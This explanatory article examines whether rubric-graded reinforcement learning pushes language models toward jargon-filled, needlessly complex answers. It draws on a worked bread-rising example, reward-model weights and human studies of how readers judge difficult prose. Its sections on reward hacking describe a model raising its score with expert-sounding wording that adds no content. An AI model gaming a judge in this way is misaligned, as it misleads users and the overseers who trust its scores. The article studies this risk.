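# Rewarding apparent expertise: whether grading rubrics push AI models toward obscure answers

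## What does it mean to reward apparent expertise, and why might it make answers obscure?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, first learn to predict text. Developers then train them further by scoring their answers. A program can score a sum or a piece of code by checking the result, but most questions people ask chatbots cannot be checked this way. Developers therefore often score answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria, usually with a weight for each. A person can apply the rubric, but training involves so many answers that another AI model usually does it. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the systems whose technical reports describe rubric-like criteria in training or data preparation.

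Some rubrics give credit for correct facts and also for depth, sophistication, or the expertise an answer seems to have needed. A judge sees only the text, and long words and dense sentences can look like evidence of all these qualities. If judges do treat them as evidence, a model trained against such a rubric could learn to write prose that is harder to read and no more informative.

### Two answers to one question

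A plain answer to the question "Why does bread rise?" is "Yeast eats sugar and gives off gas. The stretchy dough traps the gas, so the loaf swells." A technical answer is "Volumetric expansion of the loaf results from the retention, within a viscoelastic dough matrix, of the gas that yeast liberates in metabolising saccharides."

The two make the same claims. Saccharides are sugars, and metabolising them is roughly eating them. A viscoelastic material stretches and also slowly flows, which is close to what a baker means by stretchy. (A cereal scientist might say that "viscoelastic" is slightly more exact. The extra exactness does nothing to explain why the loaf rises.)

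Real expertise in an answer is correct, specific and relevant content, and the two answers here have the same amount of it. A more expert answer might add that the gas is carbon dioxide, that the dough stretches because of gluten, a protein network that forms when flour takes up water, and that the oven's heat sets the loaf in its swollen shape. A writer can say all of that in short sentences. Apparent expertise consists of the features that make an answer look expert, whether or not it is more correct or useful. The technical answer has many of these features, and it would have just as many if it falsely claimed that yeast metabolises sodium chloride (table salt).

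A cue is a surface feature, such as long words or citations, from which a judge infers quality. Relying on cues can be reasonable. People who know a subject tend to use its terms, so vocabulary is normally some evidence that a writer knows the subject. It is much weaker evidence once a writer can produce the vocabulary without the knowledge and earns points for doing so.

Jargon is the specialised vocabulary of a field, such as "saccharides" and "viscoelastic". Some jargon is useful because it has no everyday equivalent, as with "gluten". Needless complexity is difficulty of wording or structure that an editor could remove without losing content or precision. "Volumetric expansion of the loaf results from" is needlessly complex for every reader, even a cereal scientist, because "the loaf swells" means the same thing. An answer is obscure if its intended reader finds it harder to understand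 than the content requires, so "viscoelastic" may be clear in a food-science seminar but obscure in a reply to a ten-year-old.

### How a rubric becomes a training signal

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe a typical version of the procedure. For each prompt, the policy (the model in training) writes 16 answers. An AI judge reads each answer alongside 7 to 20 criteria that another model has written for that prompt, and marks each criterion as met or not met. An essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3, and a criterion about avoiding some pitfall 0.9. The score is then:

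score = (total weight of the criteria the answer meets) ÷ (total weight of all the criteria)

Each update to the policy makes higher-scoring kinds of answers more likely and lower-scoring kinds less likely, and the cycle repeats with new prompts.

Scoring methods vary. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives every criterion the same weight, so the score is the share of criteria that the answer passes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) allows negative weights for undesirable properties, so an answer gains by avoiding them. Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge read the whole rubric and give a single mark from 1 to 10. An impression created by the wording could then affect the entire mark, whereas a checklist would confine it to particular criteria.

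*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) points out that when a rubric's points are added up, answers that pass quite different sets of criteria can end up with the same total. A model trained on that total is rewarded as much for seeming deep as for getting a fact right, if the two criteria carry equal weight.

Suppose the rubric for the bread question has four criteria. The answer should explain that yeast makes gas from sugar (weight 1.0), explain that the dough traps the gas (1.0), avoid false claims (0.9), and show an expert's depth of understanding (0.7). The weights add up to 3.6. Both bread answers meet the first three criteria, which earns each of them 2.9. If the judge finds expert depth only in the technical answer, that answer scores 3.6 ÷ 3.6 = 1.00 and the plain answer scores 2.9 ÷ 3.6 = 0.81.

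Suppose that half of the policy's 16 answers look like the plain one and half like the technical one. The average score is about 0.90. Group relative policy optimisation, the common training method that Gunjal and colleagues use, compares each answer with the others in its group, so the update favours the technical wording. Only criteria on which the answers differ can affect the update. Every answer meets the criteria about facts and false claims, so these have no influence, even though they make up four fifths of the total weight. A minor criterion that is sensitive to style may therefore matter most when the model already gets the facts right.

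Instead of a rubric, an older method uses a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then gives any new answer a numerical score. People can't tell from the model why one answer scored higher than another. They can at least read a rubric, though someone or something still has to decide what "depth" means in a particular case.

Both kinds of score are stand-ins for what developers want, and training on a stand-in can lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without improving what the score was meant to measure, or while making it worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) connects this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. Early in training, a higher score usually goes with a better answer. Under stronger pressure, the model moves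 towards unusual answers whose scores no longer reflect their quality. This can happen without the model intending it. In the bread example, moving from plain to technical wording raises the score by 0.19 without helping a lay reader.

Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two possible faults. The judge may credit an answer for a criterion it does not meet, as when it mistakes the word "viscoelastic" for depth. A better judge would fix that error, but the rubric itself may also be badly designed, so that even a very good judge favours the worse answer. A criterion that asked outright for technical vocabulary would be an example, since the technical bread answer does meet it.

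### Isolating and measuring difficult wording

To find out whether a judge is responding to wording or content, researchers use matched pairs of answers, which have the same content but differ in one feature. The two bread answers are roughly such a pair. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) build their pairs by having a language model rewrite an answer to add a feature such as jargon, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compare the two rewritten versions so that any traces of the rewriting appear in both.

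It is hard to write plain and jargon-filled versions of an answer that have the same content. In an illustration from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the plain answer is that exercise helps to keep blood pressure and body weight healthy. The jargon version adds a mechanism, "adipocyte lipolysis", which is the breakdown of fat in fat cells. A judge who preferred the jargon version might be rewarding that extra content.

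The most common way to put a number on difficulty is a readability score, which estimates how hard a text is from the length of its sentences and words. The Flesch-Kincaid grade formula is:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The result is a US school grade, so 8 suits a reader of about thirteen and a score above 12 suggests university level. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, developed the formula for the US Navy, whose training manuals were too hard for many of their users. They gave 531 enlisted personnel a standard reading test and passages from the manuals with every fifth word missing. A passage counted as ninth-grade material, for example, if half of the people who read at that grade could fill in at least 35% of the gaps. The formula is the combination of sentence length and syllable count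 that best fitted the grades of 18 such passages.

The plain bread answer scores 0.39 × 8.5 + 11.8 × 1.118 − 15.59 = 0.9, which corresponds to the first year of school. The technical answer gives the same explanation but scores 0.39 × 23 + 11.8 × 1.957 − 15.59 = 16.5, which corresponds to the last year of a university degree.

| Version of the bread answer | Words | Sentences | Syllables | Grade |
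|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 17 | 2 | 19 | 0.9 |
| Technical | 23 | 1 | 45 | 16.5 |
| Technical words in shorter sentences | 20 | 2 | 40 | 11.9 |

The last row comes from this rewrite: "Yeast metabolises saccharides and liberates gas. The viscoelastic dough matrix retains the gas, and volumetric expansion of the loaf results." The grade drops by more than four, but the rewrite doesn't help a reader who was stuck on "viscoelastic". Kincaid and colleagues knew that a writer can easily lower a score by cutting sentences in two.

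The formula also doesn't measure whether a word is familiar. Replacing "yeast" in the plain answer with "barm", an old word for the yeasty froth on fermenting beer, leaves the grade unchanged, though far fewer people would understand the answer. The formula doesn't measure truth either. Changing "sugar" to "salt" makes the answer false and lowers its grade to 0.2. AHRQ's *Tip 6. Use Caution With Readability Formulas for Quality Reports*, guidance from a US government health agency, adds that the formulas ignore how well a text is organised, and that different formulas can rate the same passage several grades apart. The agency still considers them useful as a warning that a text may be too hard.

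Readability formulas can also rate a text as harder than it is. Kincaid and colleagues suspected that technical terms inflate the grade for technicians who already know them. The formulas also don't account for whether a text defines its hard terms. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) describes a summary about acute respiratory distress syndrome that explains the term as a very serious lung disease. People rated it 4.05 out of 5 for ease of reading, but most of the formulas put it at college level or above. Across the paper's 60 summaries, the correlation between Flesch-Kincaid grades and human ratings was only 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Language models' ratings of the same summaries had correlations of up to 0.56 with the human ratings. *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) also found that model-based measures matched human ratings better than the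 formulas did, though still far from perfectly.

A rise in a model's Flesch-Kincaid grade after training is good evidence that its words or sentences got longer. It is weaker evidence that readers understand less, and no evidence about whether the harder answers contain more information.

### Four conditions

For rubrics to push models towards obscure answers in the way described above, four things have to be true together.

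1. The rubric credits apparent expertise. "Shows an expert's depth of understanding" leaves room for this, and so does a single overall mark. "Explains that the dough traps the gas" leaves very little.

2. The judge infers expertise from difficult wording. A judge who looked for additional claims in the technical bread answer would find none, and would give both answers the same mark for depth.

3. The policy can easily produce that wording. If none of the 16 answers is technical, there is no difference in style for the scores to pick out. Ease also matters relative to the alternative: a model that cannot explain what gluten does may still be able to write "viscoelastic dough matrix", and then jargon is the cheaper way to earn the point.

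4. Nothing else in the score offsets the gain. Suppose the bread rubric had a further criterion, with a weight of 0.7, that a reader without scientific training could follow the answer. The plain answer would meet it and the technical one would not, both would score 3.6 ÷ 4.3 = 0.84, and the advantage would be gone. With a weight of only 0.3, the technical answer would still win by 0.92 to 0.82.

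Besides the criteria, the training objective may also counteract a push toward obscure answers. The standard objective that Shan and Shao give subtracts a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting version, which limits all changes, including those in style.

If any one of the conditions fails completely, rewarding apparent expertise won't make answers obscure, although models might still write obscurely for other reasons. More often, each condition will hold to some degree, and even a weak preference in the judge could matter over thousands of updates if nothing counteracts it. Testing the conditions requires different kinds of evidence. Published rubrics show what earns credit, and matched pairs of answers show how people and AI judges respond to difficult wording. Only comparing a model's answers before and after training can show whether the model adopts that wording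 and whether the rest of the score restrains it.

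## Which grading schemes credit depth or difficulty, and for what reasons?

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), researchers at NVIDIA, tried to split "helpfulness" into qualities that people could rate separately. In *HelpSteer*, about 200 raters in the United States scored about 37,000 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Complexity means an answer's intellectual depth, ranging from what anyone with basic language skills could have written to what "requires deep domain expertise to author". The researchers included it because "people tend to trust experts more".

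That explains why people might prefer an answer that seems to come from an expert, but it doesn't show that they are better off with it unless the answer contains what an expert knows.

The raters' instructions put more stress on wording. They describe a complex answer as one with "sophisticated language with enhanced vocabulary". A rating of 0 is for language that a child could follow, and a rating of 4, labelled "Expert", is for technical vocabulary and "elevated language that someone at the simple or basic level may not understand". The level descriptions also mention who could have written the answer, but not how much true or relevant information it contains. A rater who followed them would probably give the technical bread answer a much higher complexity rating than the plain one, although the two make the same claims. Wang, Dong and colleagues later measured the complexity of their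 models' answers by Flesch-Kincaid grade and counted a higher grade as better.

They had other reasons for collecting the ratings. Models trained on an earlier dataset had sometimes oversimplified. The ratings also let users choose a level, because SteerLM, the training method, trains a model to match whatever ratings the user requests. A beginner could ask for low complexity and a specialist for high. In their example, the low-complexity answer to "What is gravity?" calls it the force that pulls everything together. The high-complexity answer uses harder words but also includes more physics, adding that gravity results from the curvature of spacetime.

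When Wang, Dong and colleagues left the correctness ratings out of training, the model's answers became less truthful and their average grade rose from 8.7 to 9.0. They warned that training could produce complex-sounding answers with little basis in fact.

### How much complexity counts in NVIDIA's reward model

The raters did not seem to value complexity much. Its correlation with helpfulness was 0.24, compared with 0.85 for correctness. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected a second dataset with answers from stronger models and at least three raters per answer. The correlation with helpfulness fell to 0.18 for complexity and rose to 0.94 for correctness. The researchers welcomed the lower correlation for complexity because a reward model could learn from the data that complex answers are not much more helpful. Raters in this dataset also agreed less about complexity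 than about helpfulness (0.43 compared with 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Complexity nevertheless has a large weight in the reward model that NVIDIA built from these ratings, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. The model predicts all five ratings for an answer. For users who want a single number, the model card from NVIDIA recommends this sum:

score = 0.3 × helpfulness + 0.74 × correctness + 0.46 × coherence + 0.47 × complexity − 0.33 × verbosity

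The weights came from a search, in steps of 0.01, for the combination that did best on RewardBench, not from a principle that complexity should count for more than helpfulness. RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and a reward model succeeds when it scores the better answer higher. The chosen weights gave an accuracy of 92.0%. Using helpfulness alone lowered accuracy by only 1.0%, so the other four ratings together added very little, and even that gain was measured on the same test used to choose the weights.

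The raw weights also make complexity look more important than it is, because complexity ratings vary less than correctness ratings. The table below shows each weight multiplied by the standard deviation of the human ratings in *HelpSteer2*, which gives the effect of a typical difference between answers.

| Rating | Weight | Correlation with helpfulness | Standard deviation | Effect of a typical difference |
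|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.30 | 1 | 1.27 | 0.38 |
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.94 | 1.27 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Complexity | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Verbosity | −0.33 | 0.06 | 0.76 | −0.25 |

By this measure, correctness matters nearly three times as much as complexity, but complexity matters about as much as coherence, which covers clarity. The negative weight on verbosity discourages padding but not density. If complex answers also tend to be wordy, which seems likely, the score most rewards answers that pack expert vocabulary into few words.

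Suppose the reward model compares a plain answer with a technical one, and predicts the following ratings, which are invented for illustration. The technical answer is 0.1 lower on helpfulness, 0.3 lower on coherence, 1.0 higher on complexity, and equal on correctness and verbosity. Its advantage is:

(−0.1 × 0.3) + (−0.3 × 0.46) + (1.0 × 0.47) = −0.030 − 0.138 + 0.470 = 0.302

So the technical answer gets the higher total score, although the reward model rates it as less helpful and harder to follow. A mistake would usually reverse the result, because losing one point on both helpfulness and correctness lowers the total by 1.04, more than twice what a point of complexity adds.

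For their own reinforcement learning, NVIDIA's researchers used a smaller reward model and replaced this sum with 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. By that formula, the technical answer in the example would score 0.2 lower than the other. They also found that asking SteerLM for a complexity of 2 gave better answers than asking for 4. But the model card lists reinforcement learning among the uses of Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, and a developer who followed the card's advice on weights would reward complexity.

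### General impressions of depth

Few grading schemes rate difficulty this directly. In other schemes, most criteria that bear on depth require the judge to do one of three things: give a general impression of depth, check for specific content, or decide whether a stated reader could follow the answer.

MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups for comparing chatbots, has an influential judge prompt that calls for a general impression. As printed in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the prompt instructs an AI judge to consider factors such as "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail", then give a single mark from 1 to 10. It doesn't define depth or give its weight relative to accuracy.

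For mathematics and reasoning questions, the prompts list only "correctness and helpfulness" as criteria, and the judge first solves the problem or reads a reference answer. Depth is therefore a criterion mainly for questions where correctness is hard to check, and where the judge has the least evidence for testing its impression of an answer.

The MT-Bench prompt also affected the evidence for HelpSteer's complexity ratings. Leaving those ratings out of training lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 7.54 to 7.12, which might suggest that complexity makes answers more helpful. But the score came from an AI judge whose instructions mention depth and detail. (Leaving out any one of the five ratings lowered the score, so complexity was not special in this respect.)

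Later judge prompts differ on whether they credit depth. The prompt in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) has the judge consider whether answers are "helpful, relevant, and concise" and look for important missing information, but it doesn't mention depth. A prompt in *TrustJudge* (2025) includes both "depth of insight" and "clarity of guidance" as aspects of helpfulness, and has the judge give a single score from 1 to 5.

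Tests of deep research agents, AI systems that search the web and write long reports, give more weight to depth. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) grades such reports on comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability. A deep report, in the definition given by *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), "deeply analyzes causes, impacts, and trends, providing valuable insights". An AI judge turns each of these four qualities into detailed criteria for the task, weights them, and compares the report with a reference report. A score of 50 means the two are equally good.

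Du and colleagues report depth scores from 20.8 to 48.5 for 16 systems, but readability scores only from 34.5 to 49.4. If depth and readability had equal weight, differences in depth would therefore affect the ranking nearly twice as much. The wider spread in depth scores may well reflect real differences, since some of these systems did much more research than others. Du and colleagues also found that their overall scores closely tracked those of human experts.

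Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical in *ProfBench*, where they object that no expert checked the criteria and that Google's Gemini models wrote both the criteria and the reference reports. If so, "depth" could partly mean resemblance to a Gemini report.

A marking scheme can have a good reason to credit vocabulary for its own sake. *EssayJudge* (Su, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses ten traits to grade students' English essays, one of which is the variety and richness of the vocabulary. The essays are meant to show how well students write English, so vocabulary is part of what the grade should measure. That reason doesn't apply when someone asks a chatbot why bread rises, because they aren't testing its vocabulary.

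### Specific content

The large professional rubrics of 2025 mostly avoid grading on general impressions. For *ProfBench*, people with doctorates, business degrees or similar experience wrote criteria for 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. About 63% of the criteria concern reasoning, 34% concern extracting the right information, and 3% concern style. Even the reasoning criteria can be very concrete. In a task about financing vaccines, one criterion is whether the response states that vaccines are among the most cost-effective health investments.

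*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach to law and finance, with 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. Each criterion should cover one thing and be objective enough for most readers to agree on whether an answer meets it. One finance question asks how a bank can keep enough easily sold assets through a market shock. An answer earns 10 points for correctly defining the liquidity ratio, 10 for giving at least three numerical warning signs, and 7 for recommending that the bank arrange secured borrowing in advance, none of which it could earn with long words alone.

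A rubric of this kind can even penalise a display of expertise. One *PRBench* criterion, for example, subtracts points if the answer discusses Section 355 of the US tax code when that section is irrelevant. A grader scoring on a general impression of depth might reward the same passage.

Under the *PRBench* weighting instructions, experts give 4 to 7 points to criteria that "meaningfully strengthen a response by adding depth, accuracy, or completeness", and 1 to 3 points to optional details that "improve clarity or precision but do not affect the core correctness". An expert who follows this scale will normally give more points for an additional consideration than for a clearer explanation. *PRBench* also has a "Supplemental Insight" category for relevant steps or exceptions beyond the main question, but each criterion still has to name the step or exception.

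HealthBench, a test of medical conversations from OpenAI, has the largest of these rubric collections. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that it contains 48,562 criteria, written by 262 physicians. Each criterion belongs to one of five groups, and the best available indication of their relative sizes is *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts part of HealthBench for Japan. Of its 1,021 grouped criteria, 43% concern completeness, 29% accuracy, 16% awareness of context, 7% communication and 4% instruction-following. The shares in the full set may differ. Most of the largest penalties, of 8 to 10 points, are also for completeness.

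Specific criteria can still make answers harder to read if there are many of them. In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use about 26 criteria per task, so a report has to cover a lot to meet them all. For two of the three research agents they tested, longer reports tended to score somewhat higher (correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28). They think this is partly because longer reports contain more real information, but they could not rule out a preference for length. Whether a report that covers so much is needlessly complex depends on how much of it the reader wants.

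These collections are benchmarks, meant mainly to test models, though *ProfBench* also presents its approach as a way to extend reinforcement learning to professional work.

### Clarity for a stated reader

Some criteria work against obscurity, most clearly when they specify the reader. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes HealthBench's communication criteria as testing whether an answer is "appropriately technical, and easy to understand for the intended user". A doctor and a patient could therefore need different wording for the same facts. Communication criteria make up 7% of the Japanese set, but those about suitable wording probably make up less, because the category also covers structure. A few more criteria about wording may come under context awareness, which includes whether the user is a health professional.

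In an example from Sharma and colleagues, a blog post for a general audience should be logically structured, be concise and avoid "excessive jargon". *PRBench* counts suiting the answer to an expert or a non-expert as part of following instructions, and it has no category devoted to clarity. Non-experts are the users in 26% of its finance tasks and 47% of its law tasks.

Other clarity criteria don't specify a reader. One style criterion in *ProfBench* is "Present findings clearly to allow for effective use", and the readability heading in *DeepResearch Bench* requires a report that is "easy to understand". The judge has to decide for whom, and an AI judge trained on thousands of food-science papers may rate "viscoelastic dough matrix" as easy to understand. In *ProfBench* the judge doesn't see the original question, because the benchmark's designers wanted every criterion to make sense without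 it. That works well for checking facts, but it means the judge can't tell from the question whether a chemist or a schoolchild was asking.

Clarity criteria may also have little influence on training at first, because most answers already meet them. Sharma and colleagues found that the research agents had failure rates below 20% on communication. About half of all failures were on criteria for combining information from several sources or for including points that a well-informed person would expect without asking. Clarity criteria would have more influence if a model's answers became obscure enough to fail them.

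### The case for crediting depth

Suppose a chatbot answers the bread question with "Bread rises because of natural processes in the dough, and the result depends on the ingredients and the method." This is true, relevant and clear, so a rubric that credited only those qualities would give it the same mark as the answer about yeast and gas. Training against that rubric would teach a model to avoid specific claims, since they could be false and lose points.

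Developers of research benchmarks have run into versions of this problem. In early experiments, Du and colleagues found that AI judges gave nearly every report a high mark when they graded it on its own, which hid real differences in quality. Wang, Jung and colleagues complain that an educated non-specialist could answer many supposedly doctoral-level questions with a few web searches. In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma and colleagues added optional criteria to separate strong answers from adequate ones. One of their examples is an explanation of a medical treatment that also covers side effects or costs, which the user didn't ask about but a patient would probably want to know.

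I think specific criteria can do all this without mentioning depth, whenever someone has the time to write them. For example, "Explains that the dough traps the gas" is enough to separate the informed bread answer from the empty one. But such criteria take a long time to write. Each *ProfBench* task took an expert about 10 to 20 hours, including grading three answers. *ResearchRubrics* took more than 2,800 hours for 101 prompts, or about 28 hours each. Training uses far more prompts than that, so developers turn to criteria that an AI model writes, or to general ones that fit any question.

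A checklist of specific criteria also gives no credit for anything its author did not foresee. If a report on a bank failure identified a cause that none of the experts had thought of, the checklist would have no item for it. A general criterion for depth could reward that discovery, provided that the judge can distinguish it from a claim that only sounds like a discovery.

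## Do human readers and graders mistake difficult writing for expertise?

Since at least the 1970s, researchers in psychology and education have tested how people judge difficult writing, and their results conflict. Some readers thought less of authors who used needlessly long words, while some teachers and professors gave better marks to the harder of two texts that made the same points.

Many writers expect difficult writing to impress readers. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, reports that 86.4% of 110 Stanford undergraduates polled admitted to having used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent.

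Oppenheimer gives some reasons why difficult writing might make its author seem intelligent. People with large vocabularies tend to be more intelligent, so a reader who takes long words as a sign of intelligence will often be right. Readers also generally assume that writers express themselves as simply as they can, so they infer that a hard text contains hard ideas. And someone who has struggled through a passage may want to believe that it was worth the effort.

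### Experiments in which long words backfired

Oppenheimer ran five experiments on Stanford students to test whether difficult writing makes an author seem more intelligent. Each student read one version of a text and rated its author, usually for intelligence on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Students | Easier version | Harder version | Rating of easier | Rating of harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
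| 1. Application essays (scale from −7 to 7) | 71 | Original | Longest synonyms | 0.67 | −2.1 |
| 2. Descartes, with his name given | 39 in both halves | Simpler translation | More complex translation | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| 2. Descartes, as an anonymous author | | Simpler translation | More complex translation | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| 3. Sociology dissertation | 85 | Shorter synonyms | Original | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| 4. Application essay | 51 | Ordinary font | Hard-to-read font | 4.50 | 4.04 |
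| 5. Application essay | 27 | Normal print | Faint, streaky print | 4.0 | 5.0 |

In the first experiment, students read an applicant's essay for graduate study in English, decided whether to admit the applicant, and said how confident they were. Oppenheimer combined each decision and confidence rating into a score from −7 (a confident rejection) to 7 (a confident acceptance). The original essays scored 0.67 on average. When he replaced every noun, verb and adjective he could with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus, the average fell to −2.1. When he replaced only every third eligible word, it fell to −0.17. He found no sign that longer words helped either weak or strong essays.

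A thesaurus often offers words that don't quite fit, so the students may have been marking down clumsy English. Oppenheimer therefore compared two published translations of the same paragraph by Descartes. The simpler one again made the author seem more intelligent, but the other translator may have been a worse writer. For the third experiment, he took part of a dissertation abstract that was full of long words and mechanically replaced them with shorter ones. If mechanical replacement had lowered the ratings in the first experiment, it should have lowered them here too, but ratings of the author's intelligence rose by 0.54.

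Oppenheimer's explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which a reader takes in a text. It is hard to judge a stranger's intelligence from a paragraph, so readers may go by how easily they read it. In his fourth experiment, he made the same text harder to read by setting it in an awkward font, which lowered readers' ratings of the writer's intelligence by 0.46.

The fifth experiment had the opposite result. The harder version was printed with low toner, and students rated its author a full point more intelligent. Oppenheimer thinks they could see why the page was hard to read, tried not to hold this against the author, and overcorrected.

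The samples were small, and the statistical evidence is weaker than it first appears. Oppenheimer reports the main effect in each of the first four experiments as significant at the 0.05 level, but he seems to have assumed in advance which direction the effect would take, as he says he did for the fourth. Without that assumption, the p-values are about 0.09, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.10. Four results in the same direction are better evidence than one, provided that less favourable experiments didn't go unpublished. The evidence that fluency explains the effect is also mixed, because students' ratings of a text's difficulty clearly helped to account for the effect of long words only in the first experiment.

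Oppenheimer does not claim that long words always backfire. Stanford students could probably understand the harder versions. Specialists find their own jargon easy to read, and might take its absence to mean that the author is an outsider. His experiments also mainly concern needless complexity, but a long word can be the most precise one.

### Teachers and professors who preferred harder prose

English teachers usually tell students to write plainly. Rosemary Hake and Joseph Williams suspected that teachers didn't follow this advice when grading, and tested them with pairs of essays that differed only in style. One essay in each pair expressed actions with verbs (a verbal style), and the other expressed them with abstract nouns (a nominal style).

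Williams, in *Re-Evaluating Evaluating*, illustrates the verbal style with the sentence "This office needs to determine how it is going to resolve these matters." The nominal version replaces verbs with nouns, so the office has a need for "a determination in regard to the resolution of these matters". The technical bread answer is also nominal, using the nouns "expansion" and "retention" instead of verbs.

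Hake and Williams published their results in 1981. According to *Week 2 review* (2015), a blog post about their paper, the essays in each pair had the same organisation, logic, content and handwriting, with deliberate mistakes in the same places. The graders tended to prefer the nominal essays in all five experiments, including one in which the teachers realised what the researchers were probably studying.

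High school teachers favoured the nominal style whether an essay was good or bad. College composition teachers favoured it when the content was good but preferred the plain version when the content was poor, apparently because they saw the inflated language as an attempt to hide a lack of substance. The blog post gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is evidence of which style each group preferred, but not of how strongly they preferred it.

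Williams thinks the teachers were unaware of their own standards: "What many of us claim we reject we seem tacitly to prefer." If he is right, asking graders whether they value clear writing won't reveal whether they reward it. He also found that teachers marked more harshly under closer scrutiny. Average marks were highest when teachers graded at home, and lowest in a statewide examination where supervisors decided which graders to invite back.

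Armstrong (1980), in *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige*, looked for a similar preference among professors. He asked 20 faculty members about the prestige of ten management journals and compared their answers with the journals' readability scores. Journals that were harder to read tended to have more prestige, with a correlation of 0.67. The sample of ten journals is very small, however, and by Armstrong's adjusted estimate readability explained only 13% of the variation in prestige. Prestigious journals might also be harder to read because they deal with harder subjects.

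He therefore ran an experiment in which the content was supposed to stay the same. He took the conclusions of four published papers and wrote an easier version of each, and a harder version of two. He measured their difficulty with the Gunning Fog index, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs:

Fog index = 0.4 × (words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

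Each of 32 management professors read one version of every passage, without the names of the authors or journals. They rated the competence of the research from 1 to 7. The table gives their average ratings, with the Fog index in brackets.

| Topic of the paper | Easier version | Original | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping and retail growth | 3.2 (9.8) | 3.9 (16.0) | 3.6 (21.6) |
| Paying people to answer mail surveys | 3.7 (8.3) | 4.3 (15.4) | 4.1 (21.3) |
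| Marketing professional services | 3.5 (7.6) | 3.6 (14.0) | – |
| When to leave a queue | 2.9 (10.2) | 4.6 (16.7) | – |

The easier versions averaged 3.3 and the originals 4.1, and Armstrong concluded that less readable writing impresses professors. But in both cases where he wrote a harder version, the original scored slightly higher. With only about 11 professors per version, those differences could easily be chance. The easier passages were also much easier to read than anything in the most readable of the journals. The ratings therefore fit a preference for prose that sounds like a normal journal article at least as well as they fit a preference for difficulty.

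Armstrong may also have changed the content a little, because he made passages easier partly by cutting words he considered unnecessary, generally adverbs and adjectives. If some of these were qualifications, such as "probably" or "modest", cutting them could have made the research seem less careful.

### Jargon in health advice

Like many chatbot users, people who read health advice online often can't check the answers they get. In *How Experts’ Use of Medical Technical Jargon*, Zimmermann and Jucks studied 98 such readers in Germany, mostly students and none with medical training. Each read ten forum posts about nutrition myths, which the researchers presented as written by experts.

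Five of the posts used Greek or Latin medical terms and contained one complex sentence. The other five used everyday German and shorter sentences. German suits this experiment because nearly all everyday medical terms in it have a Greek or Latin synonym. An English example is "blood pressure-lowering" and "antihypertensive".

On a seven-point scale, jargon made the authors seem 0.37 points more expert, but also 0.16 points lower in integrity and 0.19 points less benevolent. Readers felt they understood the jargon posts less well (3.17 compared with 3.75 out of 5), which means they saw more expertise in posts they found harder to follow. The gain in perceived expertise is nearly half a standard deviation, about as large as the loss of judged intelligence in Oppenheimer's dissertation experiment.

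Overall, jargon barely changed how credible people found the posts. It raised credibility slightly, from 2.97 to 3.05 out of 5, in a forum described as being for medical professionals, and lowered it from 3.00 to 2.90 in a forum for laypeople. The evidence that jargon's effect depended on the audience was weak, with a one-sided p-value of 0.04.

The effect of jargon therefore depends heavily on what a judge is asked. If these readers had been applying a rubric, jargon would have raised an answer's score on "shows expertise", but not on "is believable" or "has the reader's interests at heart".

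Irrelevant jargon may be less persuasive than earlier research suggested. That research found that people preferred scientific explanations with irrelevant jargon from a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of a biological phenomenon. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, could not reproduce this "reductive allure" in three online experiments, although some of their materials and procedures were identical to the original ones. They had preregistered the experiments, recording their plans in advance, so they had less freedom to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. They suggest that the effect may be weaker than researchers had thought and may be changing over time.

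### The guru effect

Some authors gain admirers because of their obscurity. In *The Guru Effect*, Sperber argues that readers of intellectual gurus too often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp". He attributes this to how people trust authorities and interpret what they say.

When a reader can't follow a paragraph, the author may have expressed a simple idea badly, or the idea may be too hard for the reader. Bad writing is a natural explanation if the author is a stranger, but if the author has a reputation for brilliance, the reader may decide that the idea must be deep and admire the author more because it was hard to understand.

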